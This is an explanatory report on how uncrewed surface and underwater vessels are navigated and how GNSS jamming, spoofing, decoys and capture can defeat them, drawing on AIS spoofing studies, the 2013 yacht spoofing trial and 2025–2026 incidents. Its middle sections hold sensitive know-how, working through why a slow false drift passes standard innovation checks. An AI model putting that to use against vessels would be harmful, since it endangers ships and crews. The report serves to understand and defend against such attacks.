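# How autonomous vessels and underwater vehicles fail in contested waters, and how they are tested before deployment

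## What are autonomous vessels and underwater vehicles, and what do they depend on?

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, and an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with nobody aboard. A UUV that runs its mission without a tether or continuous control is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). Navies use these craft to watch shipping, survey the seabed, hunt mines and carry supplies, and Ukraine has used them to attack Russian warships. Some craft are hard to classify as surface or underwater. Hybrid CoE's *Uncrewed maritime vessels* (2024), from a European research centre on hybrid threats, classes a craft as a USV if it keeps continuous contact with the surface. The US Marine Corps' Autonomous Low-Profile Vessel, a supply boat that travels half-submerged, is a USV by that definition, and the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV)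 Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025), an official fact file, lists it among the surface craft.

Leaving out the crew saves money, because the hull needs no living space, and spares people from long or deadly missions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explains. It also removes the people who would notice when the chart doesn't match the coastline. The vehicle depends instead on satellite positioning, a communication link, and software that interprets the sensors. In contested waters, meaning waters where an adversary is trying to disrupt, deceive, capture or destroy the vehicle, each of these is a target. Each can also fail without enemy action. US Navy trials have had satellite outages and, in 2025, a collision.

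### The vehicles

The most prominent USV of 2026 is the Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic. According to the maker's figures in MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), it is 24 feet (7.3 m) long and carries up to 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles. In June a Corsair picked up two American soldiers whose helicopter had gone down off Oman and took them to where another helicopter could hoist them up. A month later three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, called this the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Army Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026).

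Some other surface craft give up speed for endurance or size. The U.S. Navy says the Saildrone Voyager, a surveillance boat that relies mainly on wind, can stay out for up to 100 days. *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) describes Seahawk, a trimaran nearly 135 feet long that carries surveillance equipment and sends data to crewed ships that hunt submarines. Ukraine's Magura is a weapon with a cruising speed of 22 knots, a top speed above 42, and a hull that rises only 1.6 feet out of the water, which makes it hard to detect on radar, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review.

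Underwater vehicles vary just as widely. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov (2026), two people can carry the REMUS 300, which surveys the seabed and looks for mines. The site also describes Boeing's Orca, an 85-foot, 85-ton diesel-electric submarine that leaves directly from the pier and can lay mines covertly. The Dive-LD, from the American defence company Anduril, is a survey vehicle that the US Navy also operates. An AUV of this sort normally carries its instructions on board, because an operator has few ways to communicate with it once it has dived.

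### Who is steering

The term "autonomous" covers at least three arrangements, which Hindustan Times' *What are Corsair sea drones?* distinguishes. Under remote control, an operator steers over a radio or satellite link, usually by watching video. On a programmed route, the boat steers itself between points that a person chose beforehand, and the operator can step in. With on-board decision-making, software identifies obstacles, changes course and continues the mission with little or no human involvement.

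A single boat may use all of these in one trip. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, thinks that groups of three to five Maguras probably travel autonomously until they are near a target, where operators take over and attack by remote control and video. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the boats are "not fully autonomous", and what the press calls a swarm is several boats whose human operators coordinate over a network. This arrangement needs a high-bandwidth link, and Ukraine uses Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite service. Russia has copied the idea. According to The Maritime Executive (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June 2026 that a group of Russian attack boats, all of which the Ukrainians destroyed, carried illicit Starlink terminals.

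The Corsair is harder to classify. Its operators plot a route and set objectives on a screen, and the software adapts the path, but the boat "must still be guided by human operators", according to SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* (2026). In Saronic's account of an exercise, carried by MarineLink, eight Corsairs logged over 4,500 nautical miles and made more than 30 autonomous harbour transits, but the company's operators worked continuously ashore and on support craft. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the boats that attacked Bandar Abbas approached "under autonomous control". That claim does not appear in the CENTCOM statement it quotes, so the strike is not good evidence of how well a boat fights without human guidance.

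Navies have their own terms for how operators and vessels divide the work. An operator "in the loop" observes or controls the vessel continuously or nearly so. An operator "on the loop" lets it run on its own until a sensor reading or the software's behaviour requires someone to step in. Warrior Maven, a defence blog, quotes both definitions from a congressional report on the US Navy's planned large USV. The Navy's *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 add "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which are meant to set what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do without waiting for headquarters.

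These distinctions determine how a boat fails. If the communications link drops, a remotely controlled boat has no pilot, but a boat that chooses its own actions continues. It acts on its sensor data and software outputs even when they are wrong.

### One patrol through the control loop

During the Salaknib 2026 exercise in the Philippines, American soldiers sent small uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) ahead of a supply ship approaching the port of Casiguran. From about six miles out, the boats navigated with their own sensors, looked for threats and sent what they found to people on land, according to Military Times (2026). The internals of such boats are rarely public, but their general design is well known. The software runs in a loop in which it estimates the boat's position, detects and classifies what is nearby, plans a path, steers along it and reports. Some of these steps repeat several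 times a second.

Position comes first, and the part that supplies it is the state estimator, often a Kalman filter (a standard algorithm from the 1960s). It predicts, measures, and then weights the two. Suppose the boat was at a known point a few seconds ago, on a known heading and at a known speed. Simple arithmetic gives its position now, but wind and current make that prediction uncertain, say by 10 metres. A receiver for GNSS (global navigation satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo) then gives a position of its own, uncertain by 5 metres. The filter squares both uncertainties and gives the measurement a weight of

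10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

If the satellite fix lies 20 metres east of the predicted point, the estimate moves 16 metres east. The remaining uncertainty is about 4.5 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the fix alone. A real filter updates speed and heading in the same way, and also uses data from a compass and inertial navigation. Inertial navigation calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation, and its error grows over time.

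The formula is vulnerable because its weights depend on the error the software assumes for each sensor, so a false satellite signal that looks accurate gets as much weight as an accurate one. Without any satellite fix, the uncertainty of the prediction grows until another source, such as radar, corrects it. MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* describes a trial for the UK Ministry of Defence in which the company Voyant located a Kraken K3 Scout boat in the Solent by comparing live radar returns with stored maps. Its software used a particle filter, a state estimator that keeps a large set of candidate positions, calculates what the sensor should detect from each, and drops those that poorly match the actual readings.

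The boat also has to detect and identify what is around it. Radar measures an object's range and bearing, cameras show its shape, and the Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which a ship announces its identity, position, course and speed. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and most large cargo ships, but many small craft have none, and warships can switch theirs off. The position in the message normally comes from the sender's own GNSS receiver, so a ship with a false fix broadcasts the error to everyone who listens. An ordinary AIS message also carries no proof of who sent it. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' measurements into one estimate or decision, is supposed to catch contradictions between sources, such as when AIS reports a ship where radar detects none.

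Classifying objects usually depends on learned models. A neural network trained on many labelled images sorts camera pictures into categories such as ships, buoys and debris, and similar networks sort sonar images under water. The rest of the loop mostly runs on equations and rules written by engineers. The planner computes a path that avoids the detected objects and follows the international collision regulations, which determine who gives way to whom, though researchers also train planners by trial and error in simulation. A controller compares the planned heading with the actual one and moves the rudder or thrusters to reduce the difference. Reporting follows a fixed message format and schedule, though a learned classifier may select which images are worth the bandwidth.

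Written rules can fail too, but an engineer can trace the failure line by line. A learned model can go wrong because the sea looks different from its training images, a problem known as distribution shift, and its output may not show any uncertainty. The later steps treat any error as correct input. If the classifier labels a drifting fishing boat as a buoy, the planner correctly applies the rule for buoys, and the controller accurately follows the resulting path.

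### Why the loop changes under water

Air absorbs very little of the radio energy that satellites and ground stations send. GNSS signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive extremely weak, but a receiver programmed with their pattern can still detect them. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, including nearly all of a GNSS signal within a few centimetres. Very low frequencies reach somewhat deeper, but they need enormous transmitters and carry very little data.

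A submerged vehicle therefore has to choose between surfacing, which gives it access to satellites and radio but ends its concealment, and using sound, which travels far in water but is slow and carries little data. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a British project in which four-foot sailing boats are to listen for acoustic signals from a large UUV so that it can stay submerged. In terms of the loop, a UUV spends most of its time predicting, with few outside measurements to correct it, and its reports may not reach anyone until it surfaces.

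### What an adversary can reach

Jamming drowns a wanted signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming deprives the state estimator of a measurement, which the software can detect, whereas successful spoofing supplies a wrong one. In deception of perception, which happens further along the loop, the camera or sonar works correctly, but someone has arranged the scene or altered the data so that the software misreads it. Decoys do this, as do adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model go wrong.

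It helps to sort adversaries by what they can reach, because each kind of access calls for a different defence.

| Access | What the adversary needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The signals | A transmitter within range | Jam or spoof GNSS, cut the operators' link, send false AIS messages |
| The scene | Objects or boats where the sensors will see them | Set out decoys, disguise a vessel, provoke avoidance manoeuvres |
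| The software | A way into networks, suppliers, updates or training data | Change commands or plant errors before the vehicle sails |
| The vehicle | A boat, a net or a tow line | Board it, take it away, copy what is inside |

Capture, the last row of the table, requires no electronics. In September 2026 Iran said that it had captured a Dive-LD that had malfunctioned during a survey. CENTCOM replied that the vehicle was an older model that neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar. Army Times reported that two Iranian boats later tried to take a Saildrone in the Strait of Hormuz and that, by CENTCOM's account, US forces destroyed the boats. Whoever holds a captured vehicle can also study its software for faults that the rest of the fleet shares.

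Navies are already spending money to counter signal interference, at least. The French company Exail announced in October that a leading navy had chosen the company's inertial navigation systems for every USV in its fleet, according to Shephard's *Fleet-wide USV agreement highlights growing demand for resilient navigation*, which does not name the navy.

### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

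The US Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025, the head of its surface development group told Fletcher. Medium-sized vessels are still rare. The Navy had about four in April 2026 and expects more than 30 by 2030, according to Military Times. In August 2025, the Navy's fact file still described much of what its small USVs did as experimentation. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that decades of naval research had led to few acquisition programmes, though its findings date from March 2025, before most of the new boats arrived.

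In the autumn of 2026, a large USV accompanied a deployed American carrier group for the first time, as The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reported. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identified it as Seahawk, citing an unnamed source, but Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* noted that the Navy had not disclosed which vessel it was or what it carried. UUVs perhaps have a firmer record. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, said that they had cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, which he thought nothing else could have done while Iran could still threaten the ships. Ukraine also claims that it used a UUV to hit a submarine inside the Russian base at Novorossiysk in December 2025. Marine Technology News' *New Year, New Gear* (2026)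 qualifies that claim with "if accurate", and Russia rejects it.

It is unclear how much the enemy was able to interfere with these operations. American aircraft had been destroying coastal radars and other defences around Bandar Abbas before the Corsairs arrived. The choice of a drone boat for a daylight attack suggests that surface vessels could by then operate at the base with little opposition, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, told Army Times that the war's public examples should count as "an iterative learning moment". He also saw too little evidence so far of a meaningful change in the use of USVs for strikes. USVs are still best suited to surveillance, which they have done for two decades.

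## How do jammed or false satellite signals lead a vessel off course?

Satellite positioning failures are better documented in public than failures of anything else an uncrewed vessel depends on, because merchant ships broadcast the positions their GNSS receivers compute and researchers can search those broadcasts for errors. In these data, which come almost entirely from crewed ships, researchers have found large-scale interference, most of it crude enough for simple software to detect. A slower kind of deception, demonstrated by researchers on a yacht in 2013, would leave almost no trace in the same data.

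### Why the signals are easy to drown out and to copy

A GNSS receiver times the signals from at least four satellites, converts the times into distances, and solves for its own position and clock error. The signals arrive with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. In *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, Jacobs compares them to a 20-watt light bulb spread across the entire Earth. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a transmitter 20 km from a boat arrives a million times stronger than one sent at the same power from a satellite 20,000 km away. An ordinary GNSS antenna receives signals from the whole sky, so it picks up the nearby one too.

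A jammer only has to overpower satellite signals. A spoofer must also copy them convincingly, which is easy to do with civilian signals. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, explains that civil GPS signals are specified in public documents, have neither encryption nor authentication, and carry highly predictable data. Military GPS signals follow a pattern that outsiders cannot predict, which protects them against imitation but not against jamming. A second civilian receiver on the same boat gives no protection against spoofing, because it picks up the same false signals.

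A false copy of a satellite signal needs less power than jamming noise because it has the pattern the receiver is searching for. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes spoofing as a plausible way to disrupt a very large area, which would generally take substantially more power to jam.

A false position can appear abruptly or gradually. In the abrupt case, the receiver loses the real signals, locks on to false ones and reports a position that may be hundreds of kilometres from the vessel. Other receivers that lock on to the same signals compute nearly the same position, wherever they really are, so the attacker doesn't need to know which vessels are in range. In the gradual case, the false position starts at the vessel's true position and slowly moves away from it, so the attacker has to track one vessel and its route throughout. Bhatti and Humphreys did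 not think this especially difficult, because radar measures another ship's position accurately and most ships follow straight lines between waypoints.

### A test that rejects jumps and accepts drift

The state estimator has a standard way to reject bad measurements. Before it uses a satellite fix, it subtracts the position it predicted from the position the receiver reports. Engineers call this difference the innovation. The estimator divides it by the spread it expects, given the uncertainty of both the prediction and the fix, and uses the fix only if the result is below a threshold, often about 3:

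|measured position − predicted position| / √(prediction uncertainty² + fix uncertainty²) < 3

In the earlier example, the boat's predicted position is uncertain by 10 metres and its satellite fix by 5 metres, so the expected spread is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 metres. If a false signal moves the reported position by 500 metres at once, the jump is about 45 times the expected spread, and the estimator discards the fix.

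Suppose the false position drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and a new fix arrives every second. The first false fix is 1 metre off, which gives a ratio of 0.09. The estimator accepts it and, with the weight of 0.8 that these uncertainties imply, moves its own estimate 0.8 metres in the false direction. Because each accepted fix also moves the next prediction in that direction, the innovation levels off at 1.25 metres, or 0.11 of the expected spread. After 30 minutes the false signal is 1,800 metres from the true position, the estimate has followed it, and the drift has not caused any rejections.

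A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because it rejects too many genuine fixes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 already rejects about one genuine fix in 370, or one every six minutes at this rate. A threshold of 0.11 would reject nine out of ten.

Jamming weakens the test further. Without a fix, the boat has to navigate by heading and speed, and an unknown current of half a metre per second makes its predicted position uncertain by 200 metres in under seven minutes. The same 500-metre error then gives a ratio of 2.5 and passes. A UUV that surfaces for a fix after hours under water has the same problem.

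### Why a current can explain the discrepancy

The obvious remedy is to compare positions over a longer period, using instruments that work without satellites. A compass gives the heading, and a speed log, a sonar that measures motion through the water, gives the speed. From these the boat can calculate where it ought to be, a method known as dead reckoning. But neither instrument registers the motion of the water itself. If wind is negligible,

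GNSS velocity − velocity through the water = current + false drift.

The instruments give only the left side of the equation. If it equals 1 metre per second, the cause may be a current of that speed with no attack, an attack in still water, or a combination of current and attack.

The autopilot then responds to the false position by steering the boat off its route. Suppose the false fixes show the boat drifting to the right of its route at 1 metre per second. The autopilot steers left to compensate, by about 7 degrees at 15 knots, and the reported track stays on the planned line while the boat actually moves left of it at 1 metre per second. Anyone aboard would see the bow pointing slightly away from the direction of travel on the chart, as it also does when a ship crosses a current.

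Bhatti and Humphreys calculated how well software could detect an attack using these instruments. Their detector combined GNSS, compass and speed log readings in a Kalman filter and modelled the current as a random quantity that changes slowly. They assumed that an attacker could pass off a drift of up to 1 metre per second as a current.

How well the detector works depends largely on how often it compares positions. If it does so every few seconds, the drift between checks is too small to stand out, and if it waits for hours, the ship may reach a hazard before the next check. For a ship that could safely stray 3 km from its route and would accept one false alarm a month, the best interval was about 100 minutes, but the worst-case attack still had a 67% chance of taking the ship past its limit undetected. That risk was close to zero with 7 km of room and exceeded 90% with 400 metres or less.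 These figures come from a mathematical model checked in simulation, and they would change with the local currents. Still, the high risk when there is little room to stray is a serious problem for a boat that has to work in a strait or a harbour approach.

### The yacht experiment of 2013

The University of Texas group had already tried the attack at sea. According to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, the researchers wanted to measure how difficult the attack would be and how easily the bridge's sensors could identify it. In June 2013, with the captain's consent, they took a spoofing device aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The device sent false signals towards the yacht's GPS antennas while the captain steered to keep the reported position within 200 metres of the planned route.

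The false position first drifted at 0.5 metres per second until the yacht was 200 metres off its route. The researchers then raised the speed to a deliberately obvious 2 metres per second until the error reached 700 metres. They later ran the recorded data through their detector, which checked it every 250 seconds. The detector did not catch the slow stage before the yacht passed the 200-metre limit. It caught the fast stage in time in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began. The yacht's speed log was out of order, so the researchers assumed a constant 15 knots.

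Because this was a friendly trial with the transmitter aboard the yacht, it is weak evidence of how hard the attack would be from another vessel. It is better evidence of what happens once a receiver accepts false signals. The captain's corrections were reasonable given the display, but they steered the yacht off its route. An autopilot that holds a GNSS track would make the same corrections.

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the experiment, they knew of no confirmed case of malicious spoofing. Cases have since been confirmed, at least of abrupt spoofing.

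### What the positions of 367,000 ships show

In the largest measurement so far, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech looked for signs of spoofing in AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels, sent between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Most of the reports came from Spire Global, a company that collects them by satellite and from ground stations. When a group of ships in the same area all report impossible movements, that suggests outside interference.

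The study first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted where the ship would be if it kept its speed and heading, and restarted whenever consecutive messages were more than seven minutes apart. The software flagged a report if it lay more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode began when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were flagged, and ended after two hours without a flagged report.

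The researchers then drew a line from each ship's last good position before an episode to its first good position afterwards, marked where lines from different ships crossed, and grouped crossings within about 50 km of one another. This step excluded ships whose errors matched no other ship's, because a faulty transponder or a crew that falsifies its own AIS messages can also produce such errors.

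The search found 31 persistent hotspots and 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. The researchers judged that at least 22 of the hotspots show strong evidence of spoofing.

| Grade | Hotspots | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asian seas | Distinctive false tracks, and outside reports of spoofing or of fighting that match them |
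| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive errors that many ships share, but no outside report |
| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic | Shared errors with a less distinctive shape |

Many ships in the Black Sea appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, dozens appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. Raymaker and colleagues suspect that air defences were directing false signals at drones and that the ships' receivers picked up those signals too.

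Nobody has an independent record of where all these ships were, so the researchers validated the results indirectly. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software flagged fewer than 1% of ships. All 31 hotspots remained when the researchers replaced the 5 km threshold with each of the other values they tested between 2 and 10 km. The ships in a typical hotspot sailed under 30 different flags, which makes collusion unlikely. The hotspots in the Gulf of Mexico and near Copenhagen also appeared in public American and Danish AIS data. The study's peer reviewers still noted that, without a record of true positions, it could not establish how often the method raises a false alarm or misses an attack.

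One of the more doubtful of the newly identified hotspots is in the Gulf of Mexico, where almost 200 ships appeared to jump north–south or east–west on 31 December 2024, in some cases over thousands of kilometres. Winkel and colleagues, who ran a similar search on AIS data from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026, discard jumps that change only latitude or only longitude, because an error in decoding a single coordinate can produce them. The Georgia Tech study does not list decoding errors among the explanations it rules out, but the match with the American data makes a fault in Spire's feed less likely.

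The evidence for spoofing is stronger in the Baltic. Winkel and colleagues also found ships' reported positions jumping to the area around Kaliningrad. They cite earlier reports of spoofing there, so the hotspots may not all be new.

Winkel and colleagues used a stricter rule for comparing ships, which required at least two to jump from about 10 km apart or less to within about 10 metres of each other. Even so, their software flagged a daily pattern around Amsterdam that may well come from faulty data, and they do not treat AIS data alone as proof of spoofing.

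Neither study measures jamming, which leaves gaps in a ship's track instead of false positions. In *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, Park, Cho and Son (2026) searched about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters for both jamming and spoofing. They kept 98 events that resemble jamming and 48 that resemble spoofing. Gaps are hard to interpret because a ship also disappears when no station receives its messages. Winkel and colleagues could not tell whether jamming or a lack of reception explained an empty area of about 25 by 50 km off St Petersburg.

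This kind of search can hardly detect the gradual pull. A drift of 1,800 metres is well below the Georgia Tech threshold, and a longer one would probably escape too, because the study's filter compares each report with a prediction based on earlier reports. A false drift of 1 metre per second adds only 420 metres over the longest gap the filter allows. The method also excludes any ship whose errors no other ship shares. Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound on global spoofing, but it barely measures slow attacks on single vessels.

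### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a crewed container ship 304 metres long, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals on its way from Sudan to Jeddah and was stuck for more than five weeks. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported that UKMTO, a British office that relays warnings to shipping, had announced the day before that several ships in the Red Sea had complained to it of GPS interference.

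Two commercial ship-tracking companies, Pole Star Global and Windward, blamed interference. Pole Star's analyst called it jamming, but he described fake signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, which is spoofing. He also called it "unsophisticated", which fits the ship's track. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) describes large jumps in the track and a reported position some 80 km inland. An innovation test would have rejected fixes like these.

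The source of the false signals had probably been active for months. Raymaker and colleagues found that the reported positions of other ships near Port Sudan had jumped onto straight false tracks in January 2025. Those tracks had the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the MSC Antonia's false track.

The link between the interference and the grounding is less certain than Schuler's headline suggests. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* says only that the ship "may have been affected". Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* reports that WK Webster, a shipping claims specialist, did not disclose a cause. When the ship returned to service later that year, Lloyd's List still wrote only of "suggested evidence". The accounts also disagree on whether the ship grounded south, west or northwest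 of Jeddah. AIS tracks cannot show what the crew saw on the bridge, or why they did not rely on radar and visual bearings when the position began to jump.

Eleven days after the grounding, EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the European Union's naval operation in the Red Sea, advised ships between Port Sudan and Jeddah to consider "traditional, non-electronic means of positioning". MSCIO (2025), an EU centre that issues security alerts to merchant ships, recorded further interference on 22 May. A crew can follow that advice with a chart and a hand compass, but a USV can do so only if its designers have given it another way to find its position.

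### Interference around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war of 2026 brought interference on a larger scale to the waters where American USVs were working. A Starboard Maritime Intelligence analysis, cited in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation*, found that at least 1,000 civilian ships in the Gulf had navigation problems in the war's opening days, from 28 February. Arun Pratap Golaya, a retired Indian naval officer, put the number at more than 1,100 vessels in 24 hours and over 1,600 within days in The New Indian Express' *GNSS disruption, asymmetric warfare emerge as key features of widening West Asia*. Jacobs reported that hundreds of ships appeared in near-perfect circles on tracking maps, and that some appeared on land.

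The interference continued for months. An expert from the British organisation Satellite Applications Catapult told a parliamentary hearing in London that jamming in the strait affected 970 ships a day in June. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), which reported the hearing in November, adds that the UK's maritime safety agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS.

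These figures are counts of ships with disturbed signals, and they don't show how far off the positions were or whether any ship left its route as a result. The sources also don't explain their counting rules well enough for the figures to be compared. The National also reports that 98% of the world's recorded GPS jamming occurs in the Gulf, but it gives no source, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the amount of interference that others report in the Baltic and the Black Sea.

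It is also unclear who is responsible. The National describes Iran as the main instigator, while The Insider reports that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also be involved, since false signals can throw satellite-guided weapons off target. According to Jacobs, neither Iran nor any foreign military has acknowledged taking part. An ally's air defences may therefore disrupt a navy's USVs in such waters as much as the enemy does.

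Raymaker and colleagues found a hotspot in this region more than a year before the war, and they argue that continuous monitoring would have revealed the danger early. But they place its centre near Abu Dhabi, over 200 km from the strait, so it was at best a warning about the wider region.

The effect of jammed or false satellite signals on uncrewed vessels is not public. The published accounts of the Corsair missions off Oman and at Bandar Abbas do not describe how the boats' satellite receivers performed.

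### Defences and their limits

Even when software recognises a false signal and discards it, the boat still has no satellite fix, which is dangerous if nobody notices. In 1995, as Bhatti and Humphreys recount, the antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and its GPS unit switched to dead reckoning. The crew trusted the displayed position until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, by which time the position was wrong by 31 km. A boat in contested waters therefore needs to protect its satellite fix and have another way to navigate if it loses the fix.

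A directional antenna array combines the signals from several small antennas so that it receives very little from the direction of a jammer but still receives from most satellites. Jacobs mentions one such product, Raytheon UK's puck-sized Landshield. An array can block fewer directions than it has antennas, so an adversary with enough transmitters can overwhelm it. A jammer on an aircraft may also be in the same part of the sky as some satellites, in which case blocking it blocks their signals too. Because the array only weakens interference by a certain factor, a sufficiently strong or close transmitter will still disrupt reception.

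Two antennas can also help detect spoofing. Real GNSS signals come from all over the sky, so the delay between the two antennas varies from signal to signal, while signals from a single spoofing transmitter come from one direction and all have the same delay. Bhatti and Humphreys considered this technique especially promising for ships, where its size and cost matter less than on a small drone. Both matter more on a boat as small as the Corsair than on a ship. An attacker could also partly imitate the range of directions of real signals by using several transmitters in different places, and detecting spoofing does not by itself restore the vessel's correct position.

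Europe's Galileo satellite system now adds cryptographic codes to the data in one of its open signals, so that suitable receivers can check that the data are genuine. This makes false data much harder to pass off, but a position also depends on when each signal arrives. If an attacker records genuine signals and resends them slightly later, the codes may still be valid while the timing is wrong. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no such codes, so a receiver that uses both systems remains partly exposed. Encrypted military signals offer stronger protection, but a navy has to consider whether to put the equipment for them on a boat that an enemy may capture. Neither authentication nor encryption prevents jamming.

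Inertial sensors, such as accelerometers and gyroscopes, receive no outside signals, so a radio transmitter cannot jam or spoof them. In principle, they can also be used to tell a current from a false drift in the satellite position. When a boat enters a current, the accelerometers register the water pushing the hull, whereas a false drift changes only the reported position.

Inertial units accumulate error. Over short periods, a constant acceleration error *a* causes a position error of about ½*at*². An error of 0.01 m/s², roughly a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. High-grade units are far more accurate and far more expensive, but a typical one still drifts by about a nautical mile per hour. That drift averages 0.5 metres per second, the same speed as the slow stage on the yacht, so a patient attacker could hide a false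 drift within the sensor's normal error.

Many systems also use satellite fixes to correct the inertial sensors while the signals are available. If the fixes are false, the estimator may treat the discrepancy as sensor error and adjust readings that were right. Keeping a separate inertial estimate that ignores GNSS and comparing it with the main one can limit this, but the separate estimate then drifts without correction. Exail's contract to equip a whole USV fleet suggests that at least one navy thinks good inertial navigation is worth its price, but it does not show how long those boats can navigate without satellites.

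**Radar and visual matching.** A position found by matching radar or visual observations of the coastline to a chart needs no satellite and does not become less accurate over time. Bhatti and Humphreys expected full use of radar to improve security significantly, but they found practical reasons why many crews do not do this. The shoreline moves with the tide, charts lack detail, and radar has range and bearing errors, so the radar image and the chart often match poorly even in normal conditions. Bhatti and Humphreys put the range of low-frequency ship radar at 20 km, so a vessel farther from shore has no coastline to match.

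Software can compare a radar image with a stored map more systematically than a busy crew can, and Voyant's trial with the Kraken boat showed that the method can work on a USV. However, the Solent is a narrow strait with land on both sides, and a low, featureless coast would be a harder test. Radar transmissions also reveal the boat to anyone listening for them. A camera avoids that but needs recognisable landmarks, which fog or darkness can hide. An adversary may try to deceive these sensors too, and Bhatti and Humphreys warned that their analysis assumed that radar and sonar were trustworthy.

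The methods work best together near land, where an inertial system can track the boat's position between radar fixes and each fix corrects the drift. In the open sea the radar has no coast to match, but the boat usually has more room for error, and the risk with the Texas detector was already close to zero at 7 km of clearance. The worst place for a USV is probably an area of shoals off a low shore. There an error of a few hundred metres can put it aground, the radar has few landmarks to match, and the hazard is under water, where radar cannot detect it.

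## How do underwater vehicles navigate and communicate, and how can both be disrupted?

GNSS jammers don't affect a submerged vehicle, because satellite signals don't reach it. It calculates its position from its own motion and exchanges messages by sound. Both methods are unreliable even without interference. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial off the Italian coast, with no adversary present, in which a vehicle about a kilometre from its partner received between 9 and 17 of every 100 messages. An operator who loses contact at that distance therefore has little reason to suspect jamming.

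### How the position error grows

The error in inertial navigation can grow with the square of time, so an underwater vehicle usually also carries a Doppler velocity log (DVL), a sonar that measures speed over the seabed. It sends several beams of sound down at an angle and measures the change in pitch of the echoes. If a vehicle moves forward at 2 metres per second and one beam points ahead, 30 degrees from the vertical, the vehicle approaches the seabed along that beam at 1 metre per second. A 300 kHz pulse then comes back about 400 Hz higher. Beams in other directions measure the other components of the velocity.

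When a vehicle navigates by measured speed, its position error grows roughly in proportion to the distance travelled. An error of 0.1% puts it 100 metres off after 100 km. Staying within that limit is hard, because a heading error of 0.06 degrees is enough to reach it. The Doppler velocity log (DVL) used at sea in *Adaptive Robust EKF with NARX-Based Velocity Prediction for High Precision AUV Navigation* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a listed accuracy of 0.4% of speed plus 0.005 metres per second. At 2 metres per second, that is a total of 0.65%, or 650 metres after 100 km if the error always points the same way. Calibration before the dive can remove part of this error, and some of the rest cancels out on a route with many turns.

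A DVL also has to be close enough to the seabed to get an echo, which for this unit means within 230 metres. Soft or uneven ground, abrupt manoeuvres and suspended particles can interrupt the measurement too. Without an echo from the bottom, a vehicle can still measure its speed through the water, but that does not include the current. An unmeasured current of 0.2 metres per second carries it

0.2 m/s × 36,000 s = 7,200 m

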